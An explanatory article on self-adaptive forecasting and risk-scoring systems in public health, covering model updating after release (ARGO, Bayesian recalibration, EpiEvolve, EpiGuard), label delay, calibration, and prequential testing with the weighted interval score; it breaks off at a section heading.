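# Self-adaptive learning systems for real-time health decisions: validation, overfitting, drift and human oversight

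## What self-adaptive decision support is

Health agencies and hospitals use predictive software to estimate how many people will need a bed in three weeks, whether a cluster of infections needs investigation, and which patients are about to get much sicker. Much of this software doesn't change after release. A self-adaptive system changes how it makes predictions after release by learning from new data, with little or no human work on each change. This is appealing because diseases, populations and reporting habits also change, which can make a fixed tool less accurate. But it is difficult to know whether a self-adaptive tool still works, because people normally test predictive software before release, and the tool has changed since its test.

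### One week in a flu season

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects counts of flu admissions from hospitals every week and publishes a forecast for the coming weeks. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, the agency had counts up to November 28. About 43 modelling groups contributed 53 forecasts that week, and CDC combined them into a single forecast, called an ensemble. The ensemble predicted between 14,200 and 53,300 national admissions for the week ending December 19.

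Suppose a state health department runs a self-adaptive model on the same calendar. On Wednesday, December 2, it receives the admission counts, and the model produces a forecast for the next three weeks. The upper end of the forecast looks bad, so staff ask hospitals to line up extra nurses and postpone some planned surgery. A week later, the count for the first forecast week comes in, but it is incomplete because some hospitals report late. In CDC's December 2 release, 33 states had complete data for the latest week from fewer than 80% of their hospitals. The software compares its forecast with the incomplete count, adjusts itself without anyone reviewing the change, and produces the next forecast. Late reports correct the count over the following weeks, after the model has already learned from it.

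That department is invented, and dozens of separate teams produce the CDC ensemble, but researchers have built the loop. *EpiEvolve* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forecasts whether COVID-19 hospitalisations in each US state will rise, fall or hold steady. The researchers ran it week by week on data from June 2021 to December 2022. Each week the system had to finalise its forecasts for all 50 states before it received any of the outcomes, and only then could it update. Machine-learning researchers call the true outcome used to score a prediction its label, and the wait for that outcome the label delay.

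### Locked, adaptive and continually learning models

Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, draw a distinction that helps classify these systems. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but the paper presents their own views, not the agency's policy.

A locked model gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive model changes in distinct, numbered versions. Its developers retrain it at what Burgon and colleagues call a modification step, and they can test the new version before anyone relies on it. A continually learning model updates with each new case or batch of data, with no separate release step. Locking a model keeps out untested behaviour, but the model's accuracy may decay as conditions change. Continual learning may adapt to those changes, but it risks unexpected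 behaviour. Burgon and colleagues present the adaptive model as a middle ground.

Other writers use the words differently. The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* gives "adaptive model" as a synonym for continual learning. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* applies "adaptive" to both near-real-time learning and scheduled retraining. Anyone who finds the word in a contract or regulation should check which kind of updating it means, because only scheduled retraining leaves time to run a test.

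Most tools in clinical use rely on locked models. According to an early FDA discussion paper, the machine learning software the agency had cleared by then typically contained only locked algorithms. Years later, *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) still found few examples of developers updating a medical model after release, even periodically.

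### What changes, and who approves the change

The obvious thing to change is a model's parameters, the internal numbers that training sets. It is not the only thing. Lu and colleagues write the weekly update in a form that makes room for another:

(θₜ₊₁, Mₜ₊₁) = U(θₜ, Mₜ, Bₜ)

θₜ stands for the parameters in week t and Mₜ for a stored memory of past forecasts, outcomes and lessons. Bₜ is the week's batch of inputs, forecasts and labels, and U is the rule that turns all of these into next week's system. In EpiEvolve the parameters do not change after the initial training, so θₜ₊₁ = θₜ, and only the memory is updated. A vendor could truthfully describe the model's weights as frozen, but the system is not locked, because the same hospital data can produce a different forecast once the memory has changed.

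The choice of model can change as well. *EpiGuard* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents an early-warning platform with a pool of more than 30 forecasting models. When a disease has enough history, the software holds back the most recent observations, has every model predict them, and picks the one with the smallest average squared error. Even if every model in the pool were old and well understood, the forecast could still jump from one week to the next because the software picked a different model. In the most extreme case, the program itself changes. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, tested during the 2025–26 US respiratory season, that uses a large language model to write, score and rewrite forecasting code.

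Rosenthal and colleagues add some less obvious entries: the instructions given to a language model, the screens people use to work with the tool, and the underlying language model, which a hospital may replace by upgrading or switching vendors. Replacing the model could alter every output even if no one at the hospital has retrained anything.

The usual reasons to modify a system, according to Burgon and colleagues, are a known change in the inputs, a visible drop in performance, a large stock of new data, or better technology. People weigh these reasons and decide whether to make the change. EpiEvolve writes new memories whenever labels arrive. It makes a larger revision when its average error rises well above the starting level, or when surveillance data show a new dominant variant. Its published procedure has no approval step, and neither does EpiGuard's procedure for choosing among its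 models. A regulator can also approve a range of updates in advance, under what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan. People then judge the rules for making changes instead of each individual change.

### Forecasts, alerts and risk scores

An outbreak forecast predicts a future count, usually with a range. Planners use it to decide on beds, staff and supplies, and in an emergency more people use it. Campbell, Oyefolu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making* that decisions then often pass to elected officials such as state governors, who can move funds or suspend laws but may have no public health training.

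The label for a forecast is available only after the forecast week has ended and the reports have come in. *Nowcast-It* puts typical reporting delays at several days for influenza and Ebola, months for tuberculosis and years for AIDS. The first published figure is usually revised. In England in the winter of 2023–24, laboratories added about 20% of each week's norovirus cases the following week, according to *An application of nowcasting methods*. *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* treats hospitalisation counts as open to revision for 40 days. The amount of revision depends on the disease and the reporting system. In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), the COVID-19 hospital data went through many revisions, while the influenza and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) figures for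 any one date changed at most once. For US COVID-19 admissions in 2024–25, Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, found that the newest available count later changed by more than a quarter in 18% of state-week combinations. A system that learns from its errors therefore has to learn early from a number that may be wrong, or wait for a better one while the epidemic continues.

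A surveillance alert flags a possible current or upcoming health event to help people decide whether to investigate. EpiGuard rates each disease in each region as OK, WATCH, WARNING or CRITICAL. The rating is CRITICAL when the region's latest count reaches the 90th percentile of its past counts, or when the forecast exceeds the highest count on record. If future counts resembled past ones, about one week in ten would be rated CRITICAL on the latest count alone. Each new count is added to the history, so the thresholds shift with the data.

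Wei and colleagues describe how China's national alert system passes its automated signals to local staff for checking and investigation. *Explainable machine learning framework for foodborne disease outbreak prediction in Eastern Province*, a case study from Saudi Arabia, proposes a similar routine that adds retraining: the model produces weekly scores, an epidemiologist assesses every alert, laboratory tests and site inspections follow, and the model is then retrained on the confirmed cases. Each alert gets its label when its investigation ends. Without an alert there may be no investigation, and a missed outbreak can then be recorded as a week without one. Hospitals have the same problem with infections that patients catch during care. *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance* (van der Werff, van Rooden and colleagues, 2025) describes semi-automated surveillance in which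 staff review only the patients whom an algorithm flags, and the system counts everyone else as free of infection.

A clinical risk score estimates a patient's chance of having some outcome. It helps a doctor or nurse decide whether to order a test, start treatment or watch the patient more closely. Staff learn the actual outcome, called the label, sooner for some predictions than for others. The sepsis models in the review by van der Werff and colleagues gave their warnings between 0 and 40 hours before onset, so staff know within a couple of days whether a warning was right. A prediction of readmission within 30 days takes 30 days to check. Public health agencies seldom run bedside scores themselves, but researchers developed many of the methods for testing changing models through work on these clinical tools.

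### The basic terms of model testing

Developers fit a model on training data and then measure its performance on separate test data. In a simulation with X-ray images, Burgon and colleagues used images from 1,050 patients to train each version of their model, another 150 to tune it and 300 to test it. The tuning data are called the "validation" set, although "validation" also means testing in general. They kept all of a patient's images in one group because a model trained on some of a patient's images has an advantage when tested on the others.

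The separation guards against overfitting, in which a model learns chance features of its training data as well as the patterns that will recur. An overfitted model performs well on the data it was trained on but badly on new cases. Campbell and colleagues give the example of a model that captures every nuance of past flu seasons but fails when a novel virus spreads differently.

A small invented example illustrates the common measures of accuracy. A sepsis model gives each of ten patients a score between 0 and 1, and four of them turn out to have sepsis.

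| Outcome | Scores |
| --- | --- |
| Sepsis (4 patients) | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 |
| No sepsis (6 patients) | 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |

Suppose the hospital sounds an alarm at 0.5 or above. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that trigger the alarm, here three out of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that do not trigger it, here five out of six, or 83%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch the fourth case but add a second false alarm. Van der Werff and colleagues say that severe infections, and systems in which a person reviews the flagged patients, generally call for high sensitivity, while milder infections and fully automated systems call for high specificity. When an outcome is rare, even high specificity leaves many false alarms. Their review includes a French algorithm for bloodstream infections in intensive care that had a specificity of 97.4%, but only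 about half of the patients it flagged had the infection.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting as half. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the case has the higher score in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking would give 1.

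Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The ten scores add up to 4.3 expected cases, which is close to the 4 actual ones, though a proper check would also look at low and high scores separately and would need far more than ten patients. If an update halved every score, the ranking would not change, so the AUROC would still be 0.875 and someone who monitored only the AUROC would notice nothing. But the model would now predict about two cases where there are four, and with the alarm still set at 0.5, no patient would trigger it, so sensitivity would fall from 75% to zero.

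A forecast range is well calibrated if it contains the outcome as often as its stated percentage. One flu model's 90% intervals contained the true count only 71.7% of the time in the 2023–24 season, according to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026). A planner who treated the top of that range as a near-worst case would have been wrong more often than the 90% label implies.

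### One version, one body of data

Every one of these measures describes a particular model on particular data. Burgon and colleagues write it as S(M|D), the score S of model M on dataset D. With a locked model and a stable population, a good score today is decent evidence about next month. With a self-adaptive system both M and D change, often together. If the score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after an update, the model may have improved, or the new test cases may simply be easier, and the two scores alone cannot settle which. (Burgon and colleagues propose separate measurements to tell these apart.)

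Lu and colleagues compared EpiEvolve with a version that never updated, so that version's accuracy could change only because the data did. It predicted the correct trend 71.3% of the time while the Omicron subvariant BA.1 dominated, and 43.1% of the time under BA.5. Over the whole period, EpiEvolve averaged 62.9%, against 56.1% for the unchanging model. The 62.9% is the average for a series of updated versions over 81 weeks of one pandemic, not the accuracy of any single version. An agency adopting the system after the final update would have received a version that had not yet predicted anything.

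*Beyond P-Values* (2026) traces the mismatch to ordinary statistical inference, which assumes that the thing being evaluated stays fixed while the evidence is collected. The paper argues that accuracy figures from a single point in time show little about how errors build up as a system keeps learning.

Label delay makes this worse. The imaginary health department's December 2 forecast extends to the week ending December 19. On CDC's calendar, the first count for that week would come out around December 23. By then the model has updated on December 9 and December 16, so the count evaluates a version that is two updates old. A readmission score that updates every night will have changed about thirty times before anyone can fully evaluate its first day of predictions.

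## How these systems learn after release

When outcomes arrive, a self-adaptive system can refit its parameters, an approach that is decades old. Alternatively, it can leave the parameters alone and update a store of past cases and lessons, which the model reads before its next prediction. This became practical with large language models, because their input can include written notes.

### Refitting a flu model every week

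ARGO refits a fairly simple formula every week, which makes it a good place to start. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, designed it to estimate current flu activity, because CDC's figures come out one to three weeks late. Its target is the percentage of patients visiting doctors who have flu-like symptoms. It followed Google Flu Trends, an earlier search-based tool that had sometimes missed badly. The formula is:

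yₜ = μ + Σⱼ αⱼyₜ₋ⱼ + Σᵢ βᵢXᵢ,ₜ + εₜ

Here yₜ is flu activity in week t, on the logit scale. The logit of a proportion p is log(p/(1−p)), and using it keeps the estimates between 0% and 100%. The first sum covers flu activity in each of the previous 52 weeks. The second covers 100 Google search terms, where Xᵢ,ₜ is the logarithm of how often people searched for term i in week t. μ is a constant and εₜ is the error.

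Each week the software recalculates μ and every α and β from the latest 104 weeks of data. That's 153 coefficients and only 104 data points, so ordinary least squares could fit the past perfectly in endless ways, most of them useless for prediction. ARGO instead minimises the squared errors plus a penalty:

Σₜ(yₜ − ŷₜ)² + λ(Σⱼ|αⱼ| + Σᵢ|βᵢ|)

ŷₜ is the formula's estimate for week t, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. On average, 14 of the 100 search terms survived in any given week. The early candidates included "march vacation" and "basketball standings", which track the flu season by coincidence, and the penalty often removed them.

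When H1N1 flu broke out in spring 2009, ARGO's first estimate was too low because past flu activity pulled it towards the usual level for the time of year. A week later, after refitting, ARGO gave less weight to past flu activity and more to the search terms. At the height of the 2012–13 season, searches surged and ARGO missed the peak by one week, while Google Flu Trends missed it by about four.

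Yang and colleagues tested ARGO on past data from March 2009 to July 2015. Its root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that counts large misses more heavily, was 39% lower than the error from repeating the previous week's figure. A simpler model, which was also refitted weekly on a two-year window but used only the last three weeks of flu activity, lowered the error by just 4%. Weekly refitting alone therefore improved accuracy only slightly, and ARGO's larger improvement also depended on the search terms and a longer history of flu activity.

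The ARGO team also reran the test using CDC's figures as first published, before corrections, and the accuracy hardly changed. Google Trends, however, gave different numbers for the same terms on different days, so the team downloaded them on 25 days in April 2015 to see how much the estimates moved. ARGO's estimates were about three times as stable as those of an earlier search-based method, but reproducing one still requires the exact download used to produce it.

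Researchers have since adapted the approach. *COVID-19 Hospitalizations Forecasts Using Internet Search Data* (2022) used it to forecast hospitalisations one and two weeks ahead. *COVID-19 and Influenza Joint Forecasts Using Internet Search Information* (2022) used data on each disease to help forecast the other in each state. The standard task has also become harder. According to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, CDC asked teams in the 2024–25 season to forecast flu admissions one, two and three weeks ahead in 53 areas, with 23 percentiles for each forecast. CDC received enough forecasts to evaluate 38 models. A model like ARGO also needs a long history, which may not exist for a new kind of data. *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* addresses this with transfer learning, which reuses what a model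 has learned from related data.

### Correcting a risk score one patient at a time

A hospital can also leave its original model alone and learn a small correction to its output. The most common correction is logistic recalibration, which *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* traces to the statistician David Cox in 1958:

corrected risk = expit(θ₀ + θ₁ logit(S))

S is the original score and expit is the inverse of logit. Changing θ₀ moves every risk up or down, while changing θ₁ spreads the risks out or squeezes them together. As long as θ₁ is positive, patients keep their ranking, so AUROC doesn't change.

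People usually do this once, on a batch of recent patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, do it continually. Their software stores a best guess for the correction, θ, and a measure of its uncertainty, the covariance matrix Σ. When a new outcome arrives, it takes one step towards the values that best explain both the new outcome and everything before it:

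θ_new = θ_old − H⁻¹g, with Σ_new = −H⁻¹

g and H are the first and second derivatives, at θ_old, of the log probability of the new outcome plus the log of the current distribution for θ. (The paper's appendix omits the minus sign in front of the second H⁻¹, which would make the variances negative.) For a single patient with predicted risk p, outcome y (1 or 0) and inputs z, and with no allowance for drift, this works out as:

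Σ_new = (Σ_old⁻¹ + p(1−p)zzᵀ)⁻¹

θ_new = θ_old + Σ_new z(y − p)

So the correction is proportional to the prediction error, y − p, and is larger when the current estimate is less certain. Suppose only θ₀ can change, and it starts at 0 with a variance of 0.25. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% turns out to have the disease. The new variance is 1/(4 + 0.16) = 0.24, and θ₀ becomes 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.19. The next patient with the same original score gets a risk of about 23%. If the first patient had not had the disease, the next would have got about 19%. With a starting variance of 0.01, the same case of disease would have raised the risk only from 20% to 20.1%. A developer can therefore make the system almost locked by choosing a small enough starting variance.

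The variance also shrinks as the number of patients grows, so the correction responds slowly to a late change. A second version of the method, MarBLR, assumes a fixed probability that the right correction has just shifted, and widens the variance to allow for it.

What sets this work apart is a guarantee. Define the loss for each patient as −log of the probability that the system gave to what actually happened. For the simpler version, after T patients and with d adjustable parameters, Feng and colleagues prove that

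average loss − average loss of the locked model ≤ (d/2T) log(1 + CT/d)

where C depends on the size of the inputs and the starting variance. With d = 2 and C = 1, the updated model can be worse than the locked one by at most 0.011 per patient on average after 500 patients, and 0.0016 after 5,000. The proof makes no assumption about how the data change. It holds even if an adversary picks the patients, provided the correction can always return to the original score. MarBLR has a weaker guarantee, with an extra term that does not fade as patients accumulate.

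The guarantee covers only the average. The updated model can do worse than the locked one for a while, or throughout for one group of patients. In one simulation, the model underneath the correction suddenly began refitting on only its 30 most recent cases. Its performance fell, and so did that of the combined system, which then recovered. In another, MarBLR used one correction for everybody. Calibration improved in both subgroups, but the remaining error was more than three times as large in the smaller group. The guarantee also weakens as the number of parameters grows, and it assumes that the recorded outcomes are right.

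Feng and colleagues then replayed 108,002 admissions to a San Francisco hospital system from 2012 to 2020, predicting chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The locked model had a calibration error of 1.526 on an index where 0 is perfect. Recalibration reduced this to 0.693, or to 0.450 with MarBLR. AUROC stayed near 0.904, as expected. To improve the ranking, they blended the original model with one retrained every 270 admissions, and AUROC rose to about 0.925. Retraining without a safeguard reached 0.924 but was less well calibrated, so the safeguard did not reduce performance in this case.

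An agency that does not want a model to change after every patient can update it only when its error grows too large. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a COVID-19 survival model that checks its calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, repeats the check every 500 patients, and recalibrates only when the calibration error exceeds 0.03. This produces fewer versions for people to check.

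### Rebuilding the model every month

Lee-St. John, Kanwar and colleagues (2024), in *Towards artificial intelligence-based disease prediction algorithms*, go much further and replace nearly everything on each run. Their software reads the records of a hospital in Abu Dhabi and estimates each adult patient's risk of a first stroke or heart attack within 12 months. Nobody cleans the data or picks the variables by hand. Each run works like this:

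1. The software lists more than 32,000 candidate variables, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and lab tests. It records most of them only as present or absent.
2. It keeps a variable if a statistical test links it to the outcome at the 5% level. It also drops risk factors so rare that a random tenth of the patients might well contain no case with that factor.
3. It trains a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 32 units, on 90% of the patients, and uses the other 10% to decide when to stop.
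4. It scores the patients who visit that month.

With that many candidates, some unrelated variables pass a 5% significance test by chance. Lee-St. John and colleagues accept this and rely on the small network, a penalty on large weights and early stopping to limit their effect. The first run kept 966 variables and the last kept 4,150.

The simulation covered 66 monthly runs, from April 2017 to September 2022, and each run used only records from before its month. Because of the 12-month label delay, even a model retrained every month learned only from visits more than a year old. The September 2022 model, for example, learned from visits up to August 2021. If the pandemic changed who came to the hospital in March 2020, the first model to train on that month's visits would have been the one for April 2021.

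AUROC rose from 0.835 in the first month to 0.874 in the last, and Lee-St. John and colleagues attribute the better predictions for the highest-risk patients to learning from new data. This improvement is hard to see among the patients a clinic would call in. Of the 100 patients with the highest scores, 27 had the outcome in the first month and 27 in the last. The odds ratio for that group rose from 21.3 to 28.9, but the outcome also became rarer among all patients, falling from 1.90% to 1.37%. The study reports no results for the April 2017 model left unchanged, so readers can't tell how much the rebuilding helped. The outcome codes are broader than the description of the outcome, since they include angina and chronic heart disease. The paper recommends that clinical staff check high-risk records before anyone uses the system, and suggests a prospective study.

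### Keeping the weights and changing the memory

In EpiEvolve, published in June 2026, Lu and colleagues trained a language model with 14 billion parameters on COVID-19 data up to the end of May 2021 and then froze its weights. Each week the model reads a prompt about each state, with recent hospital trends, vaccination rates, policies and news of variants. It picks one of five classes: substantial decrease, moderate decrease, stable, moderate increase or substantial increase. All learning after release happens through two extra slots in the prompt, one for past cases and one for rules.

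When the week's outcomes arrive, the software stores an entry for each state with the inputs, the forecast, the true class and a label for the current phase, or regime, of the epidemic. A language model also writes a one-sentence reflection on which features supported the forecast and which should have changed it, and proposes a rule.

Every four weeks, another step turns recurring reflections into IF–THEN rules. Each rule has a support count n, the number of times its conditions have applied, and a confidence c, the share of those times it was right. After each new match, the software updates the confidence:

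c ← (nc + 1)/(n + 1) if the rule was right, or nc/(n + 1) if it was wrong

Lu and colleagues give an example from Florida in the week of June 13, 2022, when the BA.5 variant was spreading. One rule predicted a moderate increase in hospitalisations if the variant news was "emerging", at least two of the last five weeks had been stable, and vaccination was below 75%. Florida met all three conditions. The rule had n = 14 and a confidence of c = 0.71, and hospitalisations did rise moderately, so the new confidence is (14 × 0.71 + 1)/15 = 0.73, with n = 15. A miss would have lowered it to 9.94/15 = 0.66.

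Ten successes in 14 trials is not much evidence. Even if the trials were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate from about 42% to 92%, and neighbouring states in one wave aren't independent. A new rule also gets its first confidence score from the same cases that suggested it, so the score is likely to start too high.

The software scores each stored entry by its similarity to the current situation, halves the score if the entry comes from a different regime, and puts the top eight entries into the prompt. An entry from a different regime with a similarity of 0.9 therefore scores 0.45 and ranks below one from the current regime at 0.6. Entries can come from the same state, its region or anywhere in the country, which helps when a new variant has just arrived and the state has no recent entries of its own.

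The system declares a new regime when the average error rises more than two standard deviations above its starting level or when a new variant becomes dominant. It then immediately writes new rules and demotes old ones without deleting them. During the test, four regime changes followed news of a variant and three followed a jump in errors.

### How well EpiEvolve did

The 81-week test produced 4,050 forecasts across five variant periods. The researchers compared EpiEvolve with the version that never updated and with one whose weights they periodically retrained on new outcomes.

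| Period | No updates | Periodic fine-tuning | EpiEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late Alpha to Delta | 58.7% | 58.7% | 62.4% |
| BA.1 | 71.3% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| BA.2 | 64.2% | 62.5% | 68.7% |
| BA.5 | 43.1% | 46.0% | 56.3% |
| BQ.1 | 45.6% | 49.0% | 58.2% |
| All 81 weeks | 56.1% | 56.6% | 62.9% |
| Recovery after a shift | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | 2 weeks |

EpiEvolve got three or four more states right each week than the model without updates. Most of the gain came late, when the training data were most out of date. Recovery time is how long a method takes to reach its own later average under the new variant, so a method that settles at a poor level still counts as recovered. The recovery times are averages over only four transitions.

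Lu and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the rules, accuracy fell to 60.4%. Removing the reflections also removed the rules, which are built from them, and accuracy fell to 59.1%. When the system ignored regimes in choosing past cases, accuracy was 60.4%. Without the drift trigger, it was 61.2%, and recovery took a week longer. So showing the model similar past cases accounts for nearly half of the improvement over the fixed model, and the written lessons account for the rest.

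The 62.9% may be slightly inflated. The researchers tested three values each for the number of retrieved cases, the interval between rule updates and the drift threshold on the same 81 weeks that produced the main result, and the default did best each time. The other settings scored between 61.2% and 62.5%, still higher than both alternatives in the table.

A bigger gap is that Lu and colleagues don't state the data vintage, meaning whether they used the hospital data as they stood each week or as corrected later. If they used corrected data, EpiEvolve learned from cleaner outcomes than a health department would have had at the time. That would favour it over the fixed model, which does not learn from outcomes at all. (The language model may also have read about these variants during its original training.)

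The paper also reports 32.5% for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub ensemble, which it calls the CDC ensemble. This comparison is unfair because the ensemble forecast a range of counts, expressed as 23 quantiles, and wasn't designed to choose among five classes. The researchers converted each quantile to a class and took the most common one. A wide forecast with its midpoint in the stable band might have five quantiles in that band and seven in "substantial increase", because that class has no upper limit and the quantiles are packed more closely at the extremes. The conversion would then record a prediction of a substantial increase, even though the ensemble's probability for that outcome was less than one in three. Under BA.5 the converted forecasts were right 13.9% of the time, worse than picking one of the five classes at random, which suggests a problem with the conversion, whatever the quality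 of the forecasts.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that predicting a trend class is not a full epidemic forecast, and that the results may depend on the wording of prompts and the quality of the rules.

### A system that refines its own procedures

EpiGuard, the early-warning platform from October 2026, stores procedures instead of lessons about the epidemic. After a successful task, it saves the data sources, processing steps, model settings and report steps as a standard procedure for that disease and region. It reuses and refines the procedure next time, without changing any model weights.

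"Successful" here means that the task finished and the report passed checks for missing fields, invalid values and consistency with the evidence. The checks don't cover whether the warning turned out to be right, so a procedure that reliably produces well-formed but mistaken warnings could become the standard one.

Wei and colleagues report forecasting errors 9.68% lower than the next-best system on Chinese data and 14.04% lower on US data. But their main experiments don't isolate the effect of the stored procedures. On the Chinese data, always using one of EpiGuard's own forecasting models gave a slightly lower error than the full system (1.34 against 1.38 on a scaled measure), so the gains may come more from good forecasting models than from anything the platform learned.

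### Comparing the two families

| System | What an update changes | Data used for an update | When an outcome can first matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARGO | Up to 153 coefficients | 104 weeks of flu and search data | The next weekly estimate after CDC publishes it |
| Bayesian recalibration | A few correction parameters | One patient or a small batch | The next prediction after the outcome is known |
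| Lee-St. John pipeline | The variables and the whole network | All earlier records with a year of follow-up | 13 months after the visit |
| EpiEvolve | Stored cases, rules and the regime label | One week of outcomes from 50 states | The next weekly forecast |

How quickly a system learns depends more on how long its labels take to arrive than on which family it belongs to. If EpiEvolve had to predict strokes 12 months ahead, it would also wait a year before it could learn from its first forecast. Once labels arrive, a system with a memory can adapt faster, because one striking case can affect its next forecast but would barely change a model refitted on years of data. It can therefore learn a mistake as quickly as a real change. Memory also reduces the need for data less than it might seem, since EpiEvolve needed a trained language model before it could start.

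Undoing an update is easy in either family of systems if someone has saved the previous state. For Bayesian recalibration, that state is a handful of numbers. ARGO can recover without help, but a bad week of data stays in its training window for two years. EpiEvolve keeps its memory in ordinary files, so staff can delete a bad rule in seconds. But the rule may already have influenced other forecasts, which the system has stored along with its reflections on them. To remove the rule's influence completely, staff would have to restore an older copy of the memory and replay the weeks since.

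Auditing involves a similar trade-off. An epidemiologist can read the rules in EpiEvolve's memory and object to one, which is much harder with thousands of network weights. But the language model may not follow a rule in its prompt, and no formula shows how much the rule affected the answer. ARGO's coefficients are harder to read than written rules, but an auditor can multiply each one by its input to see exactly how much that input contributed to the estimate.

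### Why frozen weights still need retesting

The model wrongly predicted "stable" for Florida when its prompt contained no retrieved cases or rules. Adding these from memory changed the prediction to "moderate increase", although the model's weights and the Florida data stayed the same.

The memory helped in that case, but it doesn't always. Lu and colleagues found that EpiEvolve did slightly worse than the model without memory in a handful of combinations of state and variant period, which they couldn't have learned by testing the weights alone. Most of these cases came early on, when the fixed model was still doing well.

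A useful test therefore has to cover the weights together with a saved copy of the memory, the rules, the regime label and the retrieval settings, and its result applies to that combination. This limits what one agency can learn from another's test. If two health departments installed EpiEvolve on the same day and each let it learn from local outcomes, they would have different systems after the first week's update.

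## Testing forecasts on the data available at the time

An agency can test a self-adaptive system without freezing it, as long as each forecast gets its score before the system learns from the outcome. Statisticians call this prequential evaluation, short for "predictive sequential". It tests each version at the moment when people would have relied on it. For a weekly forecasting system, the routine looks like this:

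1. New counts arrive, and staff save a copy of the data as they stand that day.
2. Staff score the older forecasts whose outcomes have just come in.
3. The system learns from those outcomes, and staff save a copy of the new version.
4. The new version issues its forecast, which nobody may edit afterwards.

The test is valid only if EpiEvolve forecasts each week before learning that week's outcome. If its memory already held Florida's outcome for a given week, it could look up the answer.

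Let ℓ be the loss, a number that is larger for worse forecasts, and let d be the label delay in weeks. After T weeks the outcomes of the most recent d forecasts are still missing, so the average loss covers only the first T − d:

L = (1/(T − d)) Σₜ ℓ(Fₜ, yₜ), for t = 1, …, T − d

Fₜ = f(θₜ, Mₜ, Dₜ)

Fₜ is the forecast issued in week t, and yₜ is the outcome it predicts. θₜ and Mₜ are the system's parameters and memory, which may be based only on the outcomes of forecasts issued in week t − d or earlier. Dₜ is the version of the data available in week t.

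The imaginary health department's three-week forecasts have a delay, d, of three weeks. The version that runs on December 9 may learn from the November 18 forecast, because the first count for it has just arrived, but not from the November 25 forecast. In a 26-week season, 23 of these forecasts would have scores by the final week. One-week forecasts have a delay of one week, so an evaluator has to apply the rule to each forecast length separately.

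The system should be tested on the counts as they stood on the day of each forecast, errors included, because it would have had nothing better. Its forecasts should be scored against the most complete count available later, since the aim is to predict what really happened. FluSight, CDC's annual flu forecasting challenge, works this way. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* scored forecasts collected until May 1, 2024, against data published on May 3. By then, hospitals had had months to correct their December counts but only days to correct those for late April.

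### The weighted interval score

Hospital forecasts usually come as ranges, so the scoring rule has to reward both accuracy and honest reporting of uncertainty. FluSight and similar challenges use the weighted interval score (WIS), where lower is better.

Take an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α. For a 50% interval α is 0.5, and for a 90% interval it is 0.1. The interval score is:

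IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval)

The distance is zero if y lies inside the interval. A forecaster therefore always pays for width, and pays extra for a miss. Each admission outside a 50% interval costs 4 points, and each admission outside a 90% interval costs 20. The WIS combines K intervals with the median forecast m:

WIS = (½|y − m| + Σₖ(αₖ/2)ISₖ) / (K + ½)

The 23 percentiles in a CDC forecast make one median and 11 intervals, but this example uses only two intervals. Suppose a forecast has a median of 100 admissions, a 50% interval of 80 to 130 and a 90% interval of 50 to 200, and the actual count is 140. The median contributes ½ × 40 = 20. The 50% interval is 50 wide and its upper end is 10 below the count, so it contributes 0.25 × (50 + 4 × 10) = 22.5. The 90% interval is 150 wide and contains the count, so it contributes 0.05 × 150 = 7.5. The total is 50,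 and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 20.

Other forecasts with the same median would have done worse:

| Forecast | 50% interval | 90% interval | WIS if the count is 140 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The one above | 80–130 | 50–200 | 20 |
| Overconfident | 95–105 | 85–115 | 33.6 |
| A single number | 100–100 | 100–100 | 40 |
| Vague | 20–300 | 0–600 | 48 |

For a single number, the WIS is simply the absolute error.

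The WIS is measured in admissions, so large states and weeks with many admissions dominate an average. One remedy is to take logarithms of the forecasts and the counts before scoring. A forecast of 100 when the count is 150 is off by 50, and a forecast of 10,000 when the count is 15,000 is off by 5,000. On a natural log scale, both errors are about 0.4. Scoring this way gives small states more influence and can change which model ranks first.

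Another common measure is the relative WIS, which compares a model's WIS with that of another forecast. A value below 1 means the model did better, but what counts as a good value depends heavily on the forecast used for comparison. InfluPaint, the model in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, had a relative WIS of 0.71 against a simple baseline in 2024–25, which ranked only 11th out of 36. The same forecasts ranked first on plain WIS. Against CDC's ensemble, which is much harder to beat than the baseline, a relative WIS of 0.89 would be remarkable.

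### How corrections leak into a test on past data

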